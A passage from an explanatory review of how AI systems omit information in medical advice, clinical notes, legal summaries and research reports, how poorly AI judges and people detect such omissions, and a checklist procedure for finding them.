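
| Model | Omission harm (0–4) | Commission harm (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
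| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

Four of the six models averaged below 0.5 for commission harm, and GPT-5.2 would rank as the safest on that measure alone. Its omission score was the second worst, but 18 of its 125 outputs were blank and each scored 4. Without the blank outputs, its average omission score is 0.64, the best of the six.

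Gringras preregistered a test of whether each model's omission harm was above 0.5, excluding blank outputs and using scenarios as the unit of analysis. Five models scored significantly above 0.5. GPT-5.2's score was not significantly above 0.5 (p = 0.08), so chance remains a plausible explanation for its result.

The scoring rules had a large effect. A second scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, used a simpler rubric in which an answer with at least one practical way forward couldn't score above 1. Of the responses that Claude had scored 1 or higher, Gemini scored 86.6% as 0. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that much of the difference came from the rubric. The simpler rubric accepts a referral to an emergency department as an adequate answer, while the original rubric treats it as leaving out what the patient asked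 for.

The two scorers also disagreed about which models withhold information from patients. With GPT-5.2 excluded, Claude scored omission harm 0.38 points higher on average when the question came from a patient than when it came from a doctor, and Gemini found a gap of 0.22. But Claude put the gap in its own answers at 0.65, while Gemini put the gap in Claude's answers at 0.06 and found most of the difference in Llama's. The evidence that models as a group give patients less information is fairly good, but the evidence about any one model is much weaker. The scenarios were chosen to provoke this behaviour, so they don't show how common it is in ordinary medical questions.

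### Notes of medical appointments

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note for the doctor to sign. Published figures on omissions from these notes vary widely, even though omissions should be easier to count in them than in open-ended advice, because a transcript shows what the doctor and patient said.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, which were recorded with actors, taken from a public collection or written for the study. The scribes produced 565 notes. A model searched these for possible errors, then two models tried to refute each important one, and a third settled disagreements. Of 5,898 suspected errors, 618 remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them. The rate falls to 24.8% when the count excludes invented names, sexes and dates, which the scribes might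 not have had to guess with access to a patient record.

Omissions made up 143 of the 618 confirmed errors, or 23.1%. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note listed a prescription without the patient's allergy status. In another, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the doctor's advice but left out the diagnosis.

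Fox and colleagues compare their result with three earlier audits in which people reviewed the notes and found that omissions made up a much larger share of the errors. The first found 54% for one product and 83% for another, the second found 76.3% across five products, and the third found 86.3% in notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts.

The counting method probably explains much of the gap. The reviewing models confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions, against 24.6% of suspected fabrications. A reviewer can search the transcript to settle whether a detail in the note was invented, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged there. If the models had confirmed omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class. The census also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, even in the wrong section. This rule explained 10 of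 the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers re-examined.

The standard of review affected the overall error rate even more. The main instruction told the reviewing models to reject any suspected error they could reasonably argue against. On a sample of 115 notes, this left 27.8% with a confirmed error. When the researchers told one of the models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the figure rose to 96.5%. Two clinicians checked samples of the errors and upheld 32 of 33 confirmed ones, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones to be genuine. The 31.3% therefore reflects a strict standard, and many of the other notes probably had faults that a doctor would want to fix.

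The percentage of errors that are omissions is also different from the percentage of notes that contain one. If a new version of a scribe invents less but leaves out just as much, omissions become a larger share of its errors although no more of them occur. Someone about to rely on a note needs to know how many notes have an omission. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one, close to the 18% in a pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which physicians rated 356 drafts of notes on their own patients. The agreement is reassuring, but both figures are probably underestimates, since the census was strict and the physicians may not have remembered everything said in the appointment.

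Some systems omit very little. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Fox and colleagues report that a scribe using video as well as sound made 10 omissions and 36 errors of commission when recording 2,160 pieces of information from simulated medication histories. They found that adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with sound alone. A scribe that only listens can't record the label on a box of pills if the patient holds it up without reading it aloud.

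### Legal summaries and scholarly answers

Legal summaries show a similar imbalance between precision and recall. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models from 2025 summarise 100 lawsuits, most filed that year, each with roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens of documents. They compared the results with legal experts' summaries on 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The list of items, designed with legal researchers, came from *ExpertLongBench* (2025).

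The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. For 10 of the 12 models, precision was at least 10 points higher than recall. The prompt defined every item, so the models didn't have to guess what the summary should cover. They did well on simple items such as filing dates but often missed rarer ones such as related cases and settlements, though a missing settlement would matter far more to most readers than a missing filing date.

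The models could find most of the missing information. When a model worked through the documents in chunks and extracted the listed items from each, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the top models' summaries. Part of this gain may be because an extracted list can be longer than a readable summary. Still, for a user with a long file and a known set of questions, extracting the answers before writing the summary seems a sensible precaution.

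Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that none of the list's 26 items covered, with an average of 6.8 such facts per summary. They scored the models on these facts separately, and the best model reached an F1 of only 17.3 out of 100. They also measured precision against the experts' summaries, so a model could lose precision for including a true fact that the expert had left out. Low precision in this study therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model made things up.

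Researchers can often spot omissions in answers about their own papers without a list to check against. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. While reading the system's answers, eight of the ten noticed that at least one missed a main point, and eight noticed missing details. In an earlier round, an expert asked how a team had tested a microphone array before using it, and judged the answer "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the test from which the team had learned the most.

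These figures count experts who saw a problem at least once, so they don't show what share of the answers had it. The system also used Mixtral-8x7B, a small and now old model. It gave the model up to 60 sentences from the papers instead of the full text, so some omissions may have come from the search that picked those sentences. The study is better evidence of what incomplete answers look like to an expert than of how often today's models produce them.

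### Research reports

Research agents search the web and write long reports on broad questions, where it is harder to say what a complete answer would contain. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built the checklists for *DRBench Pro* from Wikipedia. They started from an article, followed links to related topics for up to three steps, and turned each link into an item on whether the report covered the relationship between the two topics. The test has 144 tasks and 44,102 items, about 306 per task. The agents saw only a general question.

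Claude Opus 5 had the highest coverage of the 16 agents, at 57.04%, and Gemma 4 31B had the lowest, at 32.00%. These aren't simple shares of the list. If $B$ measures how many of the main directions a report covers and $D$ measures how far it follows chains of related facts, the score for a task is

$$S = \sqrt{B \times D}$$

A report that is weak on either measure therefore gets a lower score. Every agent scored higher on average for depth than for breadth, so the agents were better at following up a few directions than at covering all of them.

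A good report might leave out many of the 306 items, and Huang and colleagues didn't weight them by how much a reader would need them. The test is more useful for comparing agents than for judging whether a particular report is missing something important.

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its lists on what professionals cover. It draws 921 questions from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports, choosing those that analysts repeatedly address in 99 types of report. For example, a report on an oil producer should identify the company's advantage, compare it with named competitors and consider whether the advantage can last. An agent may describe the company's reserves and costs accurately but leave out the comparison.

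Ten agents scored between 49.4 and 59.5 out of 100 for completeness when judged by a DeepSeek model, and between 42.2 and 50.6 when judged by a GPT-6 model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with both judges, though its lead was too small to be certain. With the DeepSeek judge, every agent did better on questions that most professional reports address than on less common ones. Claude scored 67.1 on the common questions and 54.2 on the less common ones. The less common questions were also chosen for their analytical depth, so their difficulty may explain some of the gap.

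To test whether the score measured omissions, the researchers took a set of reports and deleted the passages that answered one question. The average score on the affected questions fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with the DeepSeek judge, while scores on unrelated questions hardly changed. Adding irrelevant text made no detectable difference.

The scores here also depended on the list of questions. When Wang and colleagues scored each agent's report only on the questions that one professional report had addressed, completeness scores rose by an average of 10.5 points and the ranking of the agents changed considerably. A user who compares a model's report with a single good example may therefore overestimate how complete the model's report is.

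### How much people leave out

Whether a model's omission rate is a reason to reject its answer depends partly on what the user would rely on instead. The best human comparison comes from NOHARM, in which Wu and colleagues gave six cases each to 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked.

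Physicians' plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But physicians with AI help still scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they left out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. This is the reverse of overreliance, which means accepting bad advice. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's, because each included things the other had missed.

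The physicians who used the AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and those who sent more messages did no better. Physicians may have left some things out because they disagreed with a suggestion or didn't bother to write down something routine, and the same strict grader would have marked these as missing. The scores also combine omissions with errors of commission, so the trial doesn't give separate omission rates for people and models.

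It isn't settled how often clinicians leave important facts out of their own medical notes. *One note in three* has no clinician-written notes for comparison. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about how badly models detect omissions, but it also audits 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the one collection with a breakdown, missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies of all grades. These figures show that clinicians' notes aren't complete records either, but not that clinicians do worse than scribes, because the audit used a different standard from the census.

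Studies that directly compare AI notes with human notes disagree about which are better. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments and gave the AI notes 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, against 3.94 for the clinicians' notes. Fox and colleagues describe a larger study of 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Its 30 raters, who didn't know who had written each note, scored the AI notes lower on every measure. Both studies used versions of the same rating scale. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, two ratings of the same note on that scale were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

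In finance, Wang and colleagues found that a typical professional report addressed only 54% of the questions listed for its type of report. This figure isn't directly comparable to the agents' scores, because it counts every question a report addresses at all, while the agents had to pass detailed checks on each one. Still, a report can meet professional standards and leave out about half of what similar reports cover. Some of those omissions are sensible choices for the company or industry.

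The other tests don't have a comparable human score. IatroBench and *DRBench Pro* rank only AI systems. The study of scholarly answers used experts as judges but didn't ask other people to answer the same questions. In the legal study, the expert's summary counts as a perfect score, so the results can't show how much a second lawyer would have left out.

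## Finding what an answer leaves out

Omissions are harder to find than false statements, which a reader can look up or recompute. The reader has to think of the missing information, such as the cheaper tariff in the heating example, before they can check it.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfect judge of individual items can fail to notice that a list is incomplete. Imagine a reviewer who always knows whether an item belongs on a list but doesn't know how long the list should be. Checking the items in a draft gives the same results whether the draft is complete or lacks two items, so the reviewer can't tell the difference without thinking of a missing item. A reviewer who knew the right number of items could tell that some were missing, but not which ones.

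Review can therefore make an answer look better without making it more complete. Suppose a list should have ten items, and a draft has six of them plus two that don't belong. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A reviewer who deletes the two wrong items raises precision to 100%, but recall stays at 60%, and further deletions can't raise it. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern in a working system in which models wrote answer keys and other models criticised them. Across 43,227 scored items, omissions from the keys were about ten times as common as wrong inclusions. Models also decided what counted as an error, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments described below.

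### Comparing a text with a shortened copy

Finding an omission should be easiest when the checker has both the complete text and the shortened one. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), then gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The two versions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens. They scored the answers by F1, so a model couldn't do well by copying the whole original.

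| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Gemini had the best average, and no model scored above 40 on code changes. Scores also tended to fall when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that models may have trouble finding a single omission.

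The researchers then gave three of the models texts with lines added instead of removed. The models scored about 99.5 at finding the additions in poems and at least 86.2 in code. This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder omissions are to find than additions, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem or a program even to someone without the original.

Fu and colleagues hypothesize that language models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism that lets the calculation for each token draw on other tokens in the text. A false or added line contains tokens to draw on, but a deleted line leaves none. To test this, the researchers marked each gap with either the words "missing line" or a row of underscores. Across three models and both markers, scores rose by an average of 35.7% relative to those for the unmarked text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet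 without reasoning, for example, went from 66.9 to 83.3 with the verbal marker.

The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, since a marker would also help a human reader by showing where to look. The average may also be slightly off, because the published scores for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick on code changes are identical with each marker, which could be a copying error. Marking the gaps doesn't work as a remedy, because whoever inserts the markers must already know where the gaps are.

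A slightly newer model did much better on two of the three kinds of text. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about making AI tests easier to repeat, reran the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. If attention makes gaps hard to notice, models can evidently still find them when the text is simple. On code changes, the model scored 44.7 with prompts based on the original paper and 23.4 with prompts based on a formal description of the task. This large difference suggests that the code score partly measures how a model interprets the instructions. Neither set of results includes the leading models of late 2026.

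A user doesn't need a language model for this kind of comparison. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve every task in their benchmark. To find which clauses have disappeared from a contract, a user should run the two versions through a file-comparison tool, and can then ask a model what the missing clauses mean.

Comparing two texts takes much more work when they don't follow the same order. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) count the small comparisons a task needs. If two documents have 100 passages each in the same order, a checker can compare them pair by pair in about 100 comparisons. If the passages are in random order, the checker may have to compare each one with every passage in the other document, for a total of 10,000 comparisons.

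Singhal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on 22 tasks and lengthened the input from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks where the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the text, and from 0.85 to 0.51 on tasks where it grows faster. Both groups include tasks unrelated to omissions, such as finding contradictions, so the averages show only the general direction. Checking a summary for omissions resembles the second, harder group because a summary rearranges its source. A summary also rewords its source, so a program that matches exact text won't be enough to find what is missing.

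### Judging an item is easier than thinking of it

Most answers don't come with a complete version for comparison, so the checker has to work out what should be there. Chen and colleagues measured how much harder this is than judging items one at a time. In one experiment, they showed a model 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked it either to list all the words that fit or to say yes or no to each word separately. A program computed the right answers, so the complete list was known.

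| Model | Judging each word (F1) | Listing the words (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low reasoning | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Without reasoning, every model was better at judging than at listing, even though it was given all the candidates. A small amount of reasoning closed the gap for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed it for Claude, probably because a reasoning trace lets the model apply the rule to each word in turn.

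Code was just as effective. When the researchers asked three small Qwen models to write the rule as a short Python function and ran it on the words, the scores were between 0.98 and 1.00. Even the model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 0.26 when it listed the words itself, wrote the rule almost perfectly. The prompt had already stated the rule, so the model only had to translate it into code. A user who wants every invoice over £5,000 or every employee whose training has expired should therefore ask for a program or a spreadsheet filter that selects them, rather than ask the model to list them from memory.

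Most lists that matter don't follow from a short rule. Chen and colleagues studied one such case by having models write tests for programs from a description of what each program should do. Qwen models judged whether a program was correct with an F1 between 0.74 and 0.90, but the tests they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. In a sample of 80 problems, reasoning raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8's tests from 0.65 to 0.86, which was still below its F1 when judging programs. Reasoning did not improve GPT-5.1's tests.

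The tests are a less direct case of omission than the word lists. The researchers examined the tests written by one of the Qwen models and found that most of the faulty ones expected the wrong output for some input. These tests rejected correct programs because of that error, rather than because the model forgot to list them.

### Reviewing a list for gaps

Chen and colleagues also tested models as reviewers. Each model saw a list of words that could express a given meaning. Some lists were complete according to WordNet, a dictionary database. Others had either two wrong words added or two right words removed. The model had to say which words it would remove and which it would add.

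| Reviewer | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions caught | Additions proposed per complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught extra items six to seven times as often as omissions. The largest model caught more omissions, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions to lists that needed none. Some of these additions may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

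GPT-5.1 had the same problem even with a mechanical rule and all 15 candidate words in view. It restored 64% of the missing words, but it also proposed an addition to 54% of the complete lists. The difference of about 9 percentage points could be due to chance. The corresponding difference for spotting extra words was 30 points. This comparison slightly understates the model's performance on missing words, because a restoration counted only if it named the right word, while any addition to a complete list counted against it. Still, a suggestion from such a reviewer that something is missing is weak evidence that anything is.

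Asking again doesn't help much either. When the researchers had Qwen models write a list ten times, merged the results and then judged each entry, the merged lists contained at most 55% of the right items. The final lists were no better overall than those from a single attempt.

### What happens when a judge is asked if anything is missing

Companies already use models as judges to check AI scribes' notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues measured how well this works on 500 pairs of notes. For each consultation, they had a model list the facts in the transcript, had other models audit the list, and used the audited list to correct a note. They then made flawed copies of the corrected notes, which lacked one fact in 298 pairs and had something added or altered in the other 202. The consultations were simulated or invented.

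The researchers tried eight designs for the judge. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also checked whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no and others gave a score out of ten. Some made one attempt and others combined eight. For each design they calculated paired discrimination, which is the chance that the judge scores the flawed note below the corrected one, with ties counting as half:

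$$D = P(\text{flawed note scores lower}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{tie})$$

A judge that guessed would score 0.5. On 495 of the pairs, the eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

Even those figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where nobody has a corrected copy to compare with. When judging single notes, the two designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones. The other designs flagged few notes of either kind.

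Changing the prompt's wording helped only a little. One judge's instructions included a sentence saying that omissions were not errors, and deleting it didn't help. Explicitly asking the judge to report omissions nearly doubled detection, from 13.1% to 25.6%, but it still missed about three-quarters of them. It wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes both with and without that request. A program that repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the best-scoring versions found no prompt that worked better on new notes.

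These tests used a GPT model on inexpensive settings, with reasoning switched off and a short limit on its answer. In a later test on 151 pairs, a high reasoning setting raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 for one of the designs. A Gemini model that always reasons also did better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with false alarms between 1% and 4%. It was still far better at catching added or altered content, so a stronger judge detects omissions better with the open question but doesn't remove the imbalance.

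### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list what the note should contain and then check the note for each item, an approach they tried in two ways.

The first was a pipeline of separate steps. A model that couldn't see the note extracted about 39 facts from the transcript. Another model removed duplicates and unsupported facts, then graded the rest by importance. A third step looked for each remaining fact in the note, and the pipeline flagged the note if it lacked any fact graded critical.

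The second was a single prompt with reasoning switched on. The prompt-rewriting program had produced it, with an instruction to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. The prompt had shown little promise until the researchers gave the model enough room to do this.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
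| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

Both methods missed most omissions, so a note that passes is only slightly safer than an unchecked one. In the researchers' census of commercial scribes, 15.4% of notes had at least one omission. If the single prompt performed as it does in the table, it would flag about 11 of every 100 notes from these scribes, and only about half of those flags would be correct. About 11% of the 89 notes that passed would still have an omission.

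Most of the gain came from checking each fact separately. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.79 when each fact got a separate verdict. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the share covered by less than 3 percentage points, so it barely changes an overall score. With the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate, averaging the verdicts caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

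Grading the facts by importance matters just as much, because good notes leave out many minor details. When the pipeline also flagged missing facts of moderate importance, it caught 59.0% of omissions but wrongly flagged 35.7% of complete notes.

Both methods did poorly when a fact was missing from its proper section but mentioned elsewhere in the note. For example, the examination section might lack a finding that the doctor's conclusion still referred to. Of the 57 test notes with this kind of omission, the pipeline caught none and the single prompt caught four. Less information is lost in such cases, but a doctor who reads only the relevant section could still miss the fact. The pipeline's coverage score was also worse than the ordinary judges at detecting added or altered content, so omissions and errors need separate checks.

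The rates changed a great deal when Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 real notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the other notes probably had omissions that an earlier, strict review had rejected. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, with 5.2% false alarms. Anyone adopting such a check would have to calibrate it on their own documents.

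The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and they designed the pipeline they recommend, so they would benefit commercially if ordinary judges looked inadequate. They declare this interest and have released the test pairs, prompts and verdicts. They report that a prompt costing a tenth as much caught more omissions than their pipeline. The study's lead author, a physician, reviewed ten disagreements and sided with the pipeline in all of them, but didn't know which verdict came from which system. The central finding doesn't depend on Composo alone, since Chen and colleagues found the same imbalance using different materials and no AI judge to decide what was right.

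### A procedure for finding omissions

These results suggest a procedure that a person can follow with or without a model's help.

1. Before reading the answer, write down the decision it is meant to support and what could change that decision.
2. List the points a good answer would have to cover. Take them from sources other than the answer, such as an official checklist, the documents behind the question, a similar case or someone who has made the same decision.
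3. Mark the points that could change the decision on their own.
4. Look for each point in the answer and copy out the passage that covers it. If there isn't one, mark the point as missing.
5. Follow up every missing point marked in step 3, however complete the rest of the answer is.
6. Add what was missing and redo the steps that depend on it. Check separately that the statements in the answer are true.

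The clinical study supports listing the points, checking them one at a time and acting on any important gap, but it doesn't show that the list must come before the answer. The model running the single prompt could see the note when it listed the facts, and it caught more omissions than the pipeline, which made its list without seeing the note. The reason to write the list first is that a person who has just read a fluent answer is likely to organise the list around the same topics. This also takes no extra work, since the list has to be written anyway.

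For the heating question, the household might write this list before opening the model's answer:

| Point to cover | Source | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the house needs in a year | Past bills | Yes, 12,000 kWh |
| Gas the boiler would burn | Boiler's data sheet | Yes, 10,800 kWh |
| Every gas tariff open to the household | Suppliers' price lists | Yes, £0.06 |
| Electricity the heat pump would use | Pump's data sheet | Yes, 4,000 kWh |
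| Every electricity tariff open to the household | Suppliers' price lists | Only £0.25; the £0.18 tariff is missing |

Using the method in the last row, the household finds the cheaper tariff without first suspecting that it exists, because the suppliers' price lists include it even if the model didn't mention it.

The second row passes even though 10,800 kWh is wrong, because this check only shows whether a point is present. The household still has to check each step to find that error.

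Points that begin with "every" or "which other" are more likely to expose a gap than points that name a single figure. If the last row had been "price of electricity", the answer would have passed with £0.25.

### When the list has the same gap

The procedure fails when the list and the answer omit the same thing. For instance, a household that gives up gas altogether also stops paying the gas supplier's daily standing charge. Neither the model's answer nor the list above includes this saving, so an answer could satisfy all five points and still make the heat pump look more expensive than it is.

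The answer and the list are most likely to share a gap when the same model writes both. The ten merged attempts in Chen and colleagues' experiment show how little a model may add by trying again. A model from another company is better because it will probably make partly different errors, but a document that covers the case or a person who knows it directly is better still. A heating installer, for example, would probably think of the standing charge at once.

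Two lists written independently give a rough idea of how much is missing from both. Suppose one has $n_1$ points, the other has $n_2$, and $m$ points appear on both. The second list caught a share $m/n_1$ of the points on the first. If it caught the same share of all the points that matter, their total number is about

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by counting how many from one catch turn up again in a second. The same method can estimate how many points an answer should cover, using two lists of points in place of the two catches. If the lists have ten and eight points, with six in common, the estimate is about 13 (10 × 8 ÷ 6). The two lists together contain 12 different points, so at least one is probably missing from both.

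The estimate is too low when both authors tend to forget the same things, because their lists then overlap more than independent lists would. Two models trained on much the same text could produce nearly identical lists, and the formula would then put the number of missing items close to zero. A large overlap is therefore reassuring only if the lists came from people or documents with different backgrounds, while a small overlap is always a reliable reason to keep looking.

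## How well people catch errors and omissions

When practising doctors reviewed AI-written messages, they caught about a third of the errors. That is well below the rate assumed in the earlier example, where an agent failed on ten tasks in 100 and a reviewer caught eight of the ten failures.

### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of the drafts. One had a typo in a drug's name, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug.

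Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Some doctors therefore edited a faulty reply but left the error in. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Yet 90% of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Every doctor worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the same emergencies when writing a reply from scratch.

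AI judges are much worse at noticing omissions than false additions, but the doctors in this study caught both at similar rates. The drug name and the vaccine advice are factual errors, while the two overlooked emergencies are closer to omissions. Five doctors caught the ketoacidosis, and the average miss rate of two-thirds implies that about seven, on average, caught each of the others.

That is weak evidence that people find both kinds equally often. With only 20 doctors, five catches are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 47%. With only two drafts of each kind, the study also can't separate the effect of the kind of error from the difficulty of the particular message. The ketoacidosis reply wasn't a pure omission either, because it offered a wrong explanation that a doctor could read and disagree with.

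A much larger experiment did find that people catch omissions less often than other errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 online workers each read one model-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and in others the researchers had removed a premise, added a contradiction or invented a detail. When asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, the workers said yes for 69.0% of the explanations with contradictions, 66.3% of those with invented details and 39.4% of those with missing premises. They also said yes for 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the errors they caught were probably caught by luck.

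Park and colleagues point out that some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to state. Moral judgments about pictures are also very different from medical advice. Still, the result is consistent with how AI judges behave, and it comes from far more participants than the study of doctors had. Participants who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as those who had read a sound explanation (3.12 against 3.23 on a seven-point scale).

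Omissions may also survive review because reviewers are unlikely to notice that a draft lacks something they wouldn't have included themselves. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small audit of 50 AI drafts, which found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invention, and the least experienced one left it in. When the physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the same six omitted items 58% of the time.

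### When the model has an answer and the person doesn't

The doctors could check the drafts against their medical knowledge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people who mostly lacked the knowledge to check the model's answers. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

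In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

Studies 2 to 4 added a financial incentive for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the model's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

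| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it (9.2% against 27.5% across the three studies). The wrong advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right by themselves. Confidence, which only Study 2 measured, was higher with AI. On a scale of 0 to 100, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 without payment and from 37.7 to 73.5 with payment.

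Payment made people ask for advice less often (4.53 times out of six in Study 3, against 5.27 without payment) and give more right answers when they had AI, but it didn't restore their willingness to decline to answer. If the rates in the table are shares of all six questions, the average paid participant in Study 3 lost about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without it. These stakes were tiny, and a bigger penalty might have had more effect.

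Because the advice was nearly always wrong, these experiments can't show that people rely on AI too much in general. Someone with a good encyclopaedia also says "I don't know" less often, and should. The participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so following them would usually have been sensible. The answers were also single facts with no working to inspect. The experiments do show that being unable to judge advice isn't enough to make people hold back from following it.

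Shaw and Nave varied whether the advice was right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Compared with having no AI, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. If those effects held whatever the mix, and the AI were right with probability $r$, the average change in accuracy would be

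$$25r - 15(1-r)$$

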